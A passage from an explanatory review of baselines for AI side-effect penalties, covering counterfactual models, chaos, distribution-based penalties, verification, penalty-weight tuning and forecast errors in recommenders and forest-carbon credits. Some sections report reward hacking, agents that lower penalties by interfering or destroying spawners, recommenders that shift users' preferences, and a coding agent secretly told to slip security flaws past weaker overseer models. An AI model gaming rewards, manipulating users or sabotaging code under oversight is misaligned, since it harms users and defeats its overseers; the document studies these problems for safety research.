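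Kim and colleagues use the results to help an agent learn. In their dinosaur game, agents trained this way hit 3.8% of the obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with an ordinary world model, though the second figure varied widely between runs. Learning doesn't require the true counterfactual here. Kim and colleagues prove that the training signal is correct on average with any causal model that fits the observable probabilities, so a model of the matching world would work as well as one of the mirrored world. An impact penalty can't rely on this result, because the two models give impacts of 0 and 0.8 for the same event. Their proof that edited outcomes can be exact has the same limitation, because it shows that the outcomes are exact under some causal model that fits the data, which may not be the real one.

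Yang and colleagues try to handle the collisions that the simpler correction gets wrong. Their model infers properties such as mass and friction from the observed event, then updates its graph of influences for another action. The predicted effect of a push can therefore depend on the situation, whereas the correction in *Counterfactual World Models* always adds the average effect.

The model infers an alternative outcome from the observed one, then infers back again, and training penalizes it if it doesn't return to the original value. This check rules out some inconsistent models, but it can't distinguish matching worlds from mirrored ones. In the mirrored world, an observed 0.9 leads to 0.1 for inaction and then back to 0.9, so the model passes. The choice between the two worlds has to be based on the assumed physical structure. The paper gives a detailed plan for experiments but reports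 no results.

### What the correction does to a stepwise penalty

A designer might hope to use the corrected estimate as the stepwise baseline. The alternative action is then the no-op, $\varnothing$, and the difference between the observed state and the baseline is

$$x_{t+1} - \big[x_{t+1} + \mu(x_t, \varnothing) - \mu(x_t, a_t)\big] = \mu(x_t, a_t) - \mu(x_t, \varnothing).$$

The observed outcome cancels, leaving only the difference the model predicts between acting and not acting. If the penalty depends only on this difference, it compares two simulated trajectories that start from the last measured state.

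As before, the shared error cancels, but effects on omitted variables, such as the flooded field, go undetected. The penalty for an action is also fixed before anyone measures the action's result. For a release of 3 units, the penalty would be 3 even if the worn outlet let out 6 units or jammed and let out none.

The inaction baseline has the same problem if the designer corrects it every day. Let $r_t = x_{t+1} - \mu(x_t, a_t)$ be the part of the real outcome that the model failed to predict, and add it to the simulated no-action world:

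$$\hat{x}'_{t+1} = \mu(\hat{x}'_t, \varnothing) + r_t.$$

Subtracting this from the real state gives $\mu(x_t, a_t) - \mu(\hat{x}'_t, \varnothing)$, so the new measurement cancels again. The water that the flooded farmers withhold disappears from the baseline too, as in the edited no-action world of Kim and colleagues, so the penalty doesn't count it.

The correction can still help a deviation measure that depends on where the two states lie and not just on how far apart they are. The fish pond beside the reservoir dries out when the reservoir's level falls below 92. Suppose the level is 92.8 and the system releases 3 units, which leaves it at 89.2. The uncorrected model puts the no-action level at 91.8, so it seems that the pond would dry out even without the release. The correction gives the true no-action level, 92.2, and the penalty now counts the drying of the pond as an effect of the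 release. Relative reachability can benefit in the same way if the model includes the pond.

Designers can also keep the prediction errors $r_t$ instead of treating them all as random. If the inflow regularly drops a few days after a release, the release may be causing it through something the model omits. But the same pattern would appear if the system tended to release water just before dry spells. Someone has to vary the system's actions independently of the weather to tell these explanations apart.

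### Trial periods of real inaction

The most direct way to check a no-action forecast is to make the system do nothing at randomly chosen times, so that the weather can't influence when it is idle. Engineers can also compare things the model omits. If they inspect the fields after periods with and without releases, they may discover flooding that no correction to the water level would reveal.

Such trials can be expensive. Suppose that the cellar's owners want to estimate its flood risk without the pump to within about 0.1, taken as two standard errors. They need

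$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n}} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } n = 96 \text{ nights}.$$

They should expect about 38 floods during the trial, compared with about 12 under the operators' usual practice.

Recording the operators' intentions reduces the harm the trial causes. Ordinary records already show what happens on nights when the operators choose to leave the pump off. With enough of these records, the owners can get the same precision by overriding the operators on only about 20 nights when the operators wanted to pump. This causes about 11 extra floods instead of 26. The remaining harm is unavoidable because the missing information is about the nights when inaction is dangerous.

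In medicine, Caruana and colleagues say it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to collect unbiased data. Doing nothing is also unsafe in a car on a winding road, so engineers would have to test inaction in a simulator, which may also leave things out. Rezende and colleagues add that actions chosen without regard to the situation rarely lead to the interesting states of a complex environment, so a model trained only on such actions would need an enormous amount of data.

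Randomised trials also let us answer the intervention question but not the counterfactual one, because the distribution of outcomes would be the same in the matching and mirrored worlds. *Counterfactual World Models* suggests paired trials, which try two actions while the same disturbance persists. If $U$ stays at 0.9 for two days, acting on one day and waiting on the other shows whether inaction yields 0.9 or 0.1. This works only if the first day's action doesn't change the conditions for the second, but a release lowers the reservoir and may leave the fields wet.

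A short pause tests the stepwise baseline better than the inaction baseline, because it shows what happens when the system stops in a world it has already changed. If a town dismissed its pump crew years ago, switching off the automatic pumps for a night won't bring the crew back. To learn what the town would be like if it had never installed the system, one would need to compare it with similar towns that don't have the system, ideally after choosing at random which towns get it first.

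## How should a baseline handle chance, chaos and uncertainty about the model?

A comparison between towns averages over many cases. But an impact penalty usually compares only two runs of the world, and where chance plays a part, they can differ even if the system did nothing.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin every day, the system can't affect the result, and the deviation is 1 whenever the coin lands differently in the two runs. If a program simulates the runs independently, the coins differ on half of all days, and all of this measured impact is spurious. If both runs use the same random draws, the coins never differ.

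A penalty that is the same for every plan doesn't change which plan scores best, but it can still make a fixed limit useless. With 20 such coins and a limit of three differences, a system that does nothing stays within the limit only about once in 800 tries.

Independent draws can also reward interference. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the system can hold it in place. Two independent flips differ with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If the system fixes the real coin at heads, it differs from the simulated coin only when the simulated coin lands tails, which has probability 0.10. The system therefore lowers its penalty by making the real coin's outcome certain.

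If both runs are simulated, giving them the same random draws removes both problems, but using the same random seed isn't quite enough. If the simulator takes its random numbers from a single list and the system's action uses one extra number, every later coin flip gets a different draw. The programmer therefore has to tie each draw to a particular event, such as Tuesday's flip. If one of the runs is the real world, the simulation would have to reuse the chance events that actually occurred, which can't be fully recovered from ordinary records.

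### The breakfast that swings an election

Using the same random draws in both runs stops helping when the world is chaotic, because tiny differences grow until they affect almost everything. If a difference doubles at every step, one millionth becomes about one after 20 steps. Two runs with the same random draws may therefore end up with different weather because a robot crossed a room in one of them.

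Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of that, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast has a large effect, but they argue that it shouldn't count as high impact, because many other minor events could have swung an election that close.

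Lindner and colleagues write that if chaotic changes do count as impact, almost every action carries a large penalty, so the system does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty weight until the system acts, the penalty no longer separates harmful side effects from chaotic changes that nobody minds. This is a serious problem if moving around is enough to set off the chaos, but less so if only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, because the designer can accept a system that avoids those.

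This problem gets worse as prediction improves. A system with a crude model can't predict how apricots at breakfast will affect the vote, so it expects no difference. If its model were excellent, it might foresee the whole chain of events, and would then have to count the result as an effect of the breakfast.

### Comparing probabilities instead of runs

Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to ask which changes someone could have predicted beforehand. They divide all possible worlds into cells, where two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on a chosen list of variables. Let $V_w$ be the values of those variables in world $w$, let $X$ be the event that the AI's start signal gets through, and let $\neg X$ be the event that something blocks it. The penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any cell:

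$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

Take two variables, the winner of the election and whether it rains. Without the AI, Alice wins with probability 0.5 and it rains with probability 0.3, independently. Suppose the AI expects the breakfast to raise Alice's chance to 0.51, while rigging the election would raise it to 0.99.

| Cell | AI off | AI makes breakfast | AI rigs the election |
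|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins, rain | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.297 |
| Alice wins, dry | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.693 |
| Bob wins, rain | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.003 |
| Bob wins, dry | 0.350 | 0.343 | 0.007 |
| Largest difference from "AI off" | | 0.007 | 0.343 |

The formula gives the intended results here. The penalty for breakfast is almost zero, even if Alice goes on to win by one vote, and the penalty for rigging is about fifty times as large. The coin from the beginning also adds no penalty, because its probabilities are the same with and without the system. A system that holds the coin at heads now gets a penalty of 0.1.

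But adding variables weakens the formula, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on billions of them. Without the weather, the penalty for rigging the election would have been 0.49 instead of 0.343. With 30 further variables that behave like fair coins, each cell is so improbable that the penalty falls below one billionth. The formula would barely penalize a stolen election in an otherwise normal world, though it would still penalize an AI that controlled all the variables, because one cell would then have a probability near 1.

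Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work too, such as half the sum of all the differences. This stays at 0.01 for the breakfast and 0.49 for the rigged election however many unaffected variables the designer adds, but it also adds up trivial effects. If an AI shifts 10,000 independent fair coins from 50% to 51% heads, half the sum is about 0.68, more than for the rigged election. The designer could instead compare each variable separately and take the largest shift, which gives 0.01 for the coins and 0.49 for the election. But that would miss changes in how variables are related, such as when two safety systems that used to fail independently now always fail at the same time.

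Another proposal is to measure how detectable the AI is. Someone receives a random sample of all the data about the world some decades later and judges whether the AI was ever switched on. If a tiny sample is enough to reach odds of ten to one, the AI's effects are widespread. Its effects are indistinguishable from chance variation if nobody could tell even from most of the data.

### Do coarse descriptions get rid of chaos?

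Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse variables are enough. The weather on a given day is a fairly coarse feature, yet it depends on tiny disturbances. An advanced system might also do better by choosing its own, finer description of the world, and the designer would then no longer control the level of detail.

They suggest penalizing some measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Let $p(s_t \mid A)$ be the probability of state $s_t$ if the system takes the actions $A$, averaged over every disturbance that doesn't come from the system, and let $p(s_t \mid B)$ be the same for the baseline's actions $B$. A chaotic world is sensitive to small disturbances from every source, so the distribution of the weather three weeks from now already covers many possibilities, and a robot that crosses a room leaves it almost unchanged.

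Comparing distributions also avoids having to know what would have happened in one particular event. But as with the reservoir valve, chance can hide what the system does. Suppose a yearly storm floods either the eastern or the western village, each with probability one half. A system that takes control of the floodgates and picks a village by flipping its own coin leaves those probabilities unchanged. Its penalty is therefore zero, even though in half of all years it floods people who would have stayed dry.

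In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that trains a system to avoid side effects by comparing its distribution of outcomes with a no-action distribution. There still doesn't seem to be one, though two pieces of work come close.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) scores agents by comparing distributions of states. Its environment is a grid where cells live or die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so patterns grow, oscillate and collapse in ways that are hard to foresee. Some levels also have "spawners", which create new cells at random. The score is based on 1,000 successive states after the agent has finished and 1,000 states from a run without the agent. It compares how often each square is alive in each set, using the earth-mover distance, which is the least amount of shifting that would turn one pattern of frequencies into the other.

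In one type of level, the agent has to walk through either a fragile green oscillator or a random yellow pattern. The yellow pattern soon grows back, so its long-run frequencies hardly change, although its exact cells will never again match those in the undisturbed run. The oscillator doesn't recover. A comparison of single states would count both as damage, whereas a comparison of distributions would mostly count the damage to the oscillator.

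The score has a noise floor on boards with random elements, where two runs without any agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would require 100,000 states per run. The method also assumes that 1,000 steps of a single run capture all of the board's typical behavior, which is reasonable for a small grid but much less so for a town.

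Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for testing, partly because it needs a full simulation, and called the choice of baseline for training an unsolved problem. For training they tried a simple starting-state penalty, which made agents less safe around the random yellow patterns. The penalty gives an agent an incentive to destroy the spawners rather than let them change the board. This is the same kind of interference as in the Sushi experiment, except that the changes come from chance rather than from a diner.

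The other work, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), does train with distributions, but to counter reward hacking, where a system scores well on a flawed reward while failing at the real aim. It subtracts a penalty for the distance between the trained policy's "occupancy measure" and that of a base policy that already behaves sensibly. An occupancy measure is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends in each state and with each action.

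In one test, a program doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. By the true reward, in thousands, the base policy scored −72.6, and a policy trained without a penalty scored −599.0. Training with the penalty on states and actions gave a score of −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. A penalty that compared only actions gave −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that slightly smaller doses look harmless one at a time but lead to very different glucose levels, so the comparison has to include the resulting states.

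Lindner and colleagues' penalty would not work with inaction as its base policy. Their preferred distance, the $\chi^2$ divergence, divides by how often the base policy visits a state. If an idle system never reaches some state, the penalty for reaching it is infinite, so a delivery robot could never deliver anything. Armstrong and Levinstein had a similar problem with the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite in their setting because the blocked signal is certain in one world and impossible in the other. A no-action version would need a bounded distance, such as half the sum of the absolute differences in visit frequency.

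### A range of possible no-action worlds

Probabilities describe chance well if the model has them right. Often the designer doesn't know them and can only say which values are possible. In the reservoir example, suppose the model now includes the stream, but the designer isn't sure how much water it brings. An inflow between 0.3 and 0.5 units a day puts the no-action level on day 10 between 93 and 95. An inflow between 0 and 0.8 puts it between 90 and 98. The true level is still 94.

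A penalty can measure the distance from the observed level to the nearest or farthest member of this set. The table gives both distances for a system that does nothing and for one that releases 3 units, which leaves the level at 91.

| No-action levels considered possible | Nothing, nearest | Nothing, farthest | Release of 3, nearest | Release of 3, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
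| 93 to 95 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 90 to 98 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

As long as the set contains the true level, the true impact lies between the nearest and farthest distances. But the less the designer knows, the more the nearest distance understates the impact. With the widest set, it gives the release no penalty. The farthest distance overstates the impact instead, giving a system a penalty of 4 units for doing nothing.

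Penalizing the farthest distance can also bring back interference, because that distance is smallest at the centre of the set. If the designer believes the inflow is between 0 and 0.6, the possible levels run from 90 to 96. If the level is 94 when the system does nothing, the penalty is 4. Releasing one unit of water brings the level to the centre, 93, and reduces the penalty to 3.

### Which way is cautious?

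Formal verification usually handles uncertainty by over-approximating the set of possibilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. This is cautious for a clause such as "never let the reservoir run dry", because extra possibilities can only add ways to fail.

Extra no-action trajectories make the clause "stay close to some no-action trajectory" easier to satisfy. A release of 4 units leaves the reservoir at 90, which is one of the levels in the widest set, so the release passes even if the clause allows no deviation. A proof that an action satisfies this clause is therefore unsound if the baseline is over-approximated. The action may violate the clause in the real world, even though each part of the model was built to be cautious.

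A hyperproperty is a requirement that compares several runs, and Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow hyperproperties as safety specifications. This clause has the form "for every run with the system, there exists a run without it that is close". According to *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (2023), verifying such a property means finding a matching "witness" for every run with the system.

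*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) treats the problem as a game in which a refuter chooses the runs after "for every" and a verifier answers with matching runs as witnesses. When the verifier works with a simplified model, it may use an answer only if the full system has a corresponding move in every case that the simplified state covers. The witnesses must therefore come from an under-approximation, which contains only runs that can definitely happen.

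| Clause | Cautious set of runs with the system | Cautious set of runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | too large | not needed |
| Stay close to some no-action run | too large | too small |
| Stay close to every no-action run | too large | too large |

If the set is too small, the verifier may reject a harmless plan because the plan's witness is missing. For the same reason, a fault-finding program can't establish a violation by exploring only some of the runs. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025) notes that such a program must also prove that no second run would match.

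When the world model is incomplete, it is hard to confirm that any witness is real. The model without the stream predicts a no-action level of 90, which can't happen. A set containing only this level is therefore not an under-approximation, even though it has just one member. Records of idle periods could supply some real witnesses if the conditions were comparable.

The last clause in the table is sound but soon becomes useless. Every possible level is at least 4 units from one end of the widest set, so a limit of 3 rules out every option, including doing nothing.

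Uncertainty is better attached to the model than to the baseline. For each possible inflow, the verifier simulates the reservoir with and without the release and compares the two. The difference is always 3, so the worst case is also 3, and the penalty for doing nothing is 0. Over-approximation is cautious again, because each extra model adds a case in which the plan has to pass. This is why a resident follows the same behavioural rule in both runs. However, the pairing requires two simulated runs, and in a chaotic model they still drift apart.

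Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that chaos makes accurate world models impossible. The first is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world. The second is that an AI needs a fairly predictable world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if an AI is dangerous enough to worry about, good models can exist. This is persuasive for deliberate schemes but barely applies to accidental side effects, which an AI can cause without predicting them. The third is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. But if the guarantee measures impact against the nearest no-action trajectory, a vaguer model can make the guarantee look stronger, because it makes it easier to prove that the system has no impact.

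### Lowering the weight until the system acts

Chance and uncertainty both change the size of the penalty, so the designer has to adjust the weight $\beta$ to match. An obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer could lower the weight a million times while the system still does nothing, and that the next reduction could skip the safe range.

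Suppose a careful plan earns a reward of 5 with an impact of 1, and a reckless plan earns 13 with an impact of 3. The system prefers the careful plan to doing nothing if the penalty weight $\beta$ is below 5, and prefers the reckless plan to the careful one if $\beta$ is below 4. A designer who tries weights of 12, 9, 6 and 3 sees no activity at the first three and reckless behaviour at the fourth. Smaller steps would help here, but if the reckless plan earned 16, the system would choose it as soon as $\beta$ fell below about 5.3 and would not choose the careful plan at any weight.

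Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable weight exists for penalties like the one in *Correlated Proxies*. They compared three policies: a safe one that had stopped learning, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. Write $J$ for a policy's observed reward and $D$ for its distance from the safe policy. If the exploiting policy is farther away than the intended one, the weight has to satisfy

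$$\frac{J_{\text{exploit}} - J_{\text{intended}}}{D_{\text{exploit}} - D_{\text{intended}}} \;<\; \beta \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{intended}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{intended}}}.$$

(The paper prints the left-hand condition with its sign reversed.) With the careful and reckless plans, this gives the range from 4 to 5.

The experiments covered four gridworlds, each tested with two distance measures and two ways of turning learned values into a policy. In one gridworld, no run had a suitable penalty weight under any of the four combinations. In another, every run had one under two combinations, and about half did under the other two. In the remaining gridworlds, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0% to 60%. The suitable weight could also differ between runs. These penalties target reward hacking, but a side-effect penalty with a fixed weight has the same structure and could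 fail in the same way.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a weight instead of searching for one. If the flawed reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the base policy and correlation $r$ with the true reward, the weight is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With $r = 0.9$, this is about $0.44\,\sigma$. The designer still has to estimate $r$, which requires some knowledge of a true reward that was too hard to write down.

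### A weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, gives up on a fixed weight. At each step, several overseers score every available action, and the penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for a default action. The system picks the action with the highest utility minus $\beta_t$ times this penalty. It then learns the loss $\ell_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that says how bad the outcome was, and updates the weight:

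$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful outcome raises the weight by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. One harmful outcome therefore offsets nine harmless ones, so the weight has no net change when 10% of outcomes are harmful.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Suppose there is a weight $\bar\beta$ above which the system always picks the default, and the default never does harm. The weight then can't rise more than one step past $\bar\beta$, so the total loss can't run far ahead of the target. After $n$ steps,

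$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\beta - \beta_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. If $\bar\beta = 3$ and the weight starts at 0, the bound is about 21% after 100 steps and 14% after 300. The early excess can actually occur, because with these numbers a system that prefers a harmful action could take it 12 times in a row before the weight is high enough to stop it.

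The main test used 300 software repair tasks in which a coding agent sometimes had hidden instructions to slip a security flaw into its patch. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, each given only part of the code.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Harmful patches accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
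| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm stays close to the target, but such a strict target leaves little benefit from the stronger agent. Hitting the target is also weak evidence of the overseers' quality. In a version with other models, a single overseer led to 7.1% harmful patches at a target of 5%, compared with 4.7% for ten. The controller makes up for a poor penalty by raising the weight, and the system then does less useful work.

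One experiment compared an adjustable weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where the agent crosses cells whose wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. Both agents took harmful steps at almost the same rate, about 23%, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, while the one with the fixed weight earned 62. With the adjustable weight, the rate of harmful steps also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

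The method still lowers the weight during harmless periods until a harmful outcome shows that the weight is too low. That can be acceptable when the harm is a faulty patch that someone can withdraw. It is no use for a disaster that can happen only once, and according to the paper, the method doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes.

The other assumptions are hard to meet with a partial world model. The default must be harmless in every situation, and letting go of a steering wheel, for example, is not always harmless. Somebody must also observe the losses. If reports arrive up to $D$ steps late, the bound rises by only $D/n$. Random errors that average out to zero matter less over time, but a consistent error does not fade. For example, if nobody measures the streams that lose water to the wells, the controller records a loss of zero and lowers the weight.

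Finally, every action other than the default must have a penalty above zero, since otherwise $\bar\beta$ may not exist. If a model without groundwater supplies the only score, pumping from the wells has a penalty of zero, and raising the weight never discourages it. Adding one overseer who knows about groundwater and scores pumping differently from the default would be enough to give pumping a penalty above zero.

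## How large have errors in no-action forecasts been where they could be checked?

The reservoir and cellar examples are invented, so they show how a no-action forecast can go wrong but not how large the errors have been in practice. Researchers have checked such forecasts for recommender systems, forest carbon credits and energy savings in buildings. Only the recommender study trains an AI system against its baseline, and its users are simulated. The forests and buildings are real, but people chose their baselines.

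### Recommender systems

A recommender system that learns to maximize engagement over a long period can increase it by changing what people like, because some tastes are easier to serve than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) discourage this with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which is a starting-state baseline. The other is the preferences the user would have developed if shown random items. This stands in for having no recommender, although a person who sees random items is still using the service. Carroll and colleagues don't use the initial preferences alone, because doing so would encourage the system to keep people's tastes from changing at all.

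To forecast the random recommender's effect, they trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network predicts a user's next preferences, and an assumed formula converts those into predicted choices, which can be compared with the user's real choices during training. To simulate a different recommender, the program draws a choice from the model, adds it to the user's history and repeats. The model has no explicit variables for other parts of the user's mental state, such as what they expect to see next, so it has to infer their influence from the history.

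Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the model on simulated users whose preferences they knew. The network learned from 7,500 records of ten steps each, without access to the rules that changed the users' preferences.

Their deviation measure takes the engagement that the chosen items get from the user and subtracts what the same items would get from someone with the baseline preferences. The published scores give these deviations from the random-recommender baseline:

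| Recommender | True deviation | Deviation according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users, no penalty | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Trained on the true users, with penalty | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Trained inside the learned model, no penalty | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Trained inside the learned model, with penalty | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The model underestimated the deviation by 59% and 39% for the two recommenders that changed users most, and overestimated it for the two that changed them least. Its errors didn't cancel even though it simulated both trajectories.

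The penalty still worked because the difference between manipulative and harmless behaviour was large enough to show despite the model's errors. Carroll and colleagues add up engagement under the user's actual, initial and random-recommender preferences. The recommender trained with a penalty inside the learned model actually scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 of the one trained on the true users. Without a penalty, the recommender trained inside the model scored 3.36. The model's errors would matter more with a fixed limit. With a limit of 6, all four recommenders would pass on the model's estimates, although the true values for two of them exceed 8.

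Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a wrong formula for how preferences lead to choices. Its predictions of preferences remained close to the best possible, but its predictions of choices got worse. Engineers can observe choices, so they could use these errors to improve the formula. A further correction deals with users whom an earlier recommender has already influenced. One network estimates their initial preferences from their later behaviour, and another simulates what would have happened from there.

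This is the closest of the three cases to an AI system that optimizes against its baseline. But the sizes of the errors depend on invented users with one-dimensional preferences, in a setting designed to reward manipulation. The true deviations would be unknown with real people.

### Forest-carbon credits

A project that protects a tropical forest can sell carbon credits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Under REDD+, the number of credits depends on the difference between the deforestation forecast without the project and the deforestation satellites then observe. This calculation compares the observed world with a simulated inaction baseline. However, the project is paid for the deviation instead of penalized for it, so it gains when the forecast overestimates deforestation.

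Most of these forecasts extend past deforestation in a nearby "reference region" into the future. They usually stay fixed for ten years and leave out later political and economic changes. West and co-authors showed the consequences in 2020 for 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. Mongabay (2020) reported that the baselines didn't properly account for government policies introduced after 2004, which had sharply reduced forest loss. The forecasts relied on the high rates from before those policies, so the projects claimed credit for some of the government's work, which is spurious impact.

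West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, then examined 27 projects in six other countries. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of areas without REDD+ projects, chosen so that its deforestation matched the site's before the project began. They used later deforestation in those areas to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project. The 18 projects with enough data were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.5 million, or 6.2%, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions.

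In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) argued that many of the comparison areas were unsuitable. For a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four comparison areas were mostly savanna, and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The whole project area lay in a logging concession, but none of the comparison areas did. One of the critics sat on an advisory group of Verra, under whose standard the projects were certified.

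West and colleagues checked their controls against deforestation before the projects began, and accepted a gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area. Ten sites had each lost less forest than that over the whole period, so even an error of 100% could pass. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. The results also depended heavily on how the program selected comparison areas. One Colombian project had 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control when one filter was used, and 2,500 hectares more without it.

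Mitchard and colleagues also criticized the satellite data. Suppose a map detects a share $R_d$ of real clearing and wrongly marks a share $R_f$ of intact forest as cleared. The measured difference between two areas of equal size is then

$$(R_d - R_f) \times \text{true difference}.$$

For drier parts of Africa they used $R_d = 0.19$ and $R_f = 0.08$, so a project that stopped all clearing would seem to have stopped only 11% of it. For wet tropical forests the figure was about 83%. They also found two calculation errors in the published version of the study. Correcting these raised the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which they acknowledge is still far from 100%. The criticism makes the estimate by West and colleagues much less certain, but it doesn't show that the projects' own forecasts were right.

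West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) respond more broadly to the industry's defences in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*. They accept that results depend on the choice of method and that no single method is definitive. But they also report that projects' own models reproduced past deforestation poorly. Among nine projects, the best accuracy score was 11.7% and three scored below 1%.

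Later evaluations cover more projects:

| Evaluation | Projects | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 6.2% |
| Mitchard and colleagues, correcting only the calculations | 18 | 9.8% |
| *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains* | 52 | 13.2% |
| Synthesis of six evaluations, 2026 | 44 | about 9% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because some refer to expected credits and others to credits that projects could trade. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* also found that 19% of projects met their reported targets. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, published the 2026 synthesis in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*. It found that 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, but that together they claimed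 10.7 times as much reduction as the independent estimates supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio was about 4.

Swinfield and colleagues also tested whether global satellite maps miss clearing that the projects' own maps detect. In project areas, a European Union map showed median deforestation of 0.26% a year, compared with a median of 0.17% reported by the projects. This weakens the general objection to global maps, but Mitchard and colleagues had criticized a different dataset.

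Swinfield and colleagues could estimate where the excess came from for 17 projects. About 57% came from reference regions that were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and about 78% came from the forecasting models. The shares add up to more than 100% because differences between maps partly offset the excess. These shares are very uncertain because there were so few projects.

### Forests where nothing happened

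These evaluations compare one estimate of the no-project world with another. In *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) chose 27 areas without a project, pretended that one had started in 2011, and predicted deforestation for the next ten years. Because no project existed, they could compare their predictions with the no-project deforestation that actually occurred.

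| Method | Fit with observed rates ($R^2$) | Average error, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the area's own past | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Forecast from similar land in the region | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Forecast from areas that resembled it ten years earlier | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Matched areas, measured afterwards | 0.85 | 0.48 |

The forecast from the area's own past explained up to 70% of the variation in the first year but only 13% over ten years. Forecasts from matched areas did better because the same changes in prices and politics affected those areas too. But they still overestimated deforestation by 0.3 percentage points a year on average, so a project that did nothing would have appeared to save forest. For comparison, independent estimates put the median reduction in the 17 projects above at 0.18% a year. If the same bias affects those estimates, the real reductions were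 smaller.

All three forecasts were too low on average, so they would have awarded too few credits. The difficulty of forecasting therefore doesn't by itself explain why the real projects' baselines were so often too high. Those projects used different formulas, and their developers also had some choice in how to set the baselines.

### Choosing a favourable baseline

West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, applied the four main permitted baseline methods to four projects. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. Some methods also let the developer choose among several risk maps, which determine how much of the region's predicted clearing falls inside the project.

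Suppose an area would lose 100 hectares a year without a project, and four permitted methods predict losses of 40, 80, 120 and 160. The average forecast is correct, but a developer who chooses the highest gets credit for 60 hectares a year without protecting any land or falsifying any data. If four methods have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the highest forecast is too high by about one standard deviation on average.

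Swinfield and colleagues found that most projects could have got a more credible estimate by using another permitted method or other settings. They add that both developers and certifiers had a financial incentive to produce more credits.

New rules remove some of this choice. Verra's VM0048 method and the ART TREES standard use average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction over five or six years, and independent data providers do the calculations. According to Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy*, Verra also shortened the crediting period from ten years to six because the past predicts the future only up to a point. But the new baselines are still forecasts, and in jurisdictions without a programme, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Governments can also still choose when to join. If they join when they expect deforestation to fall, the historical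 average will be too high.

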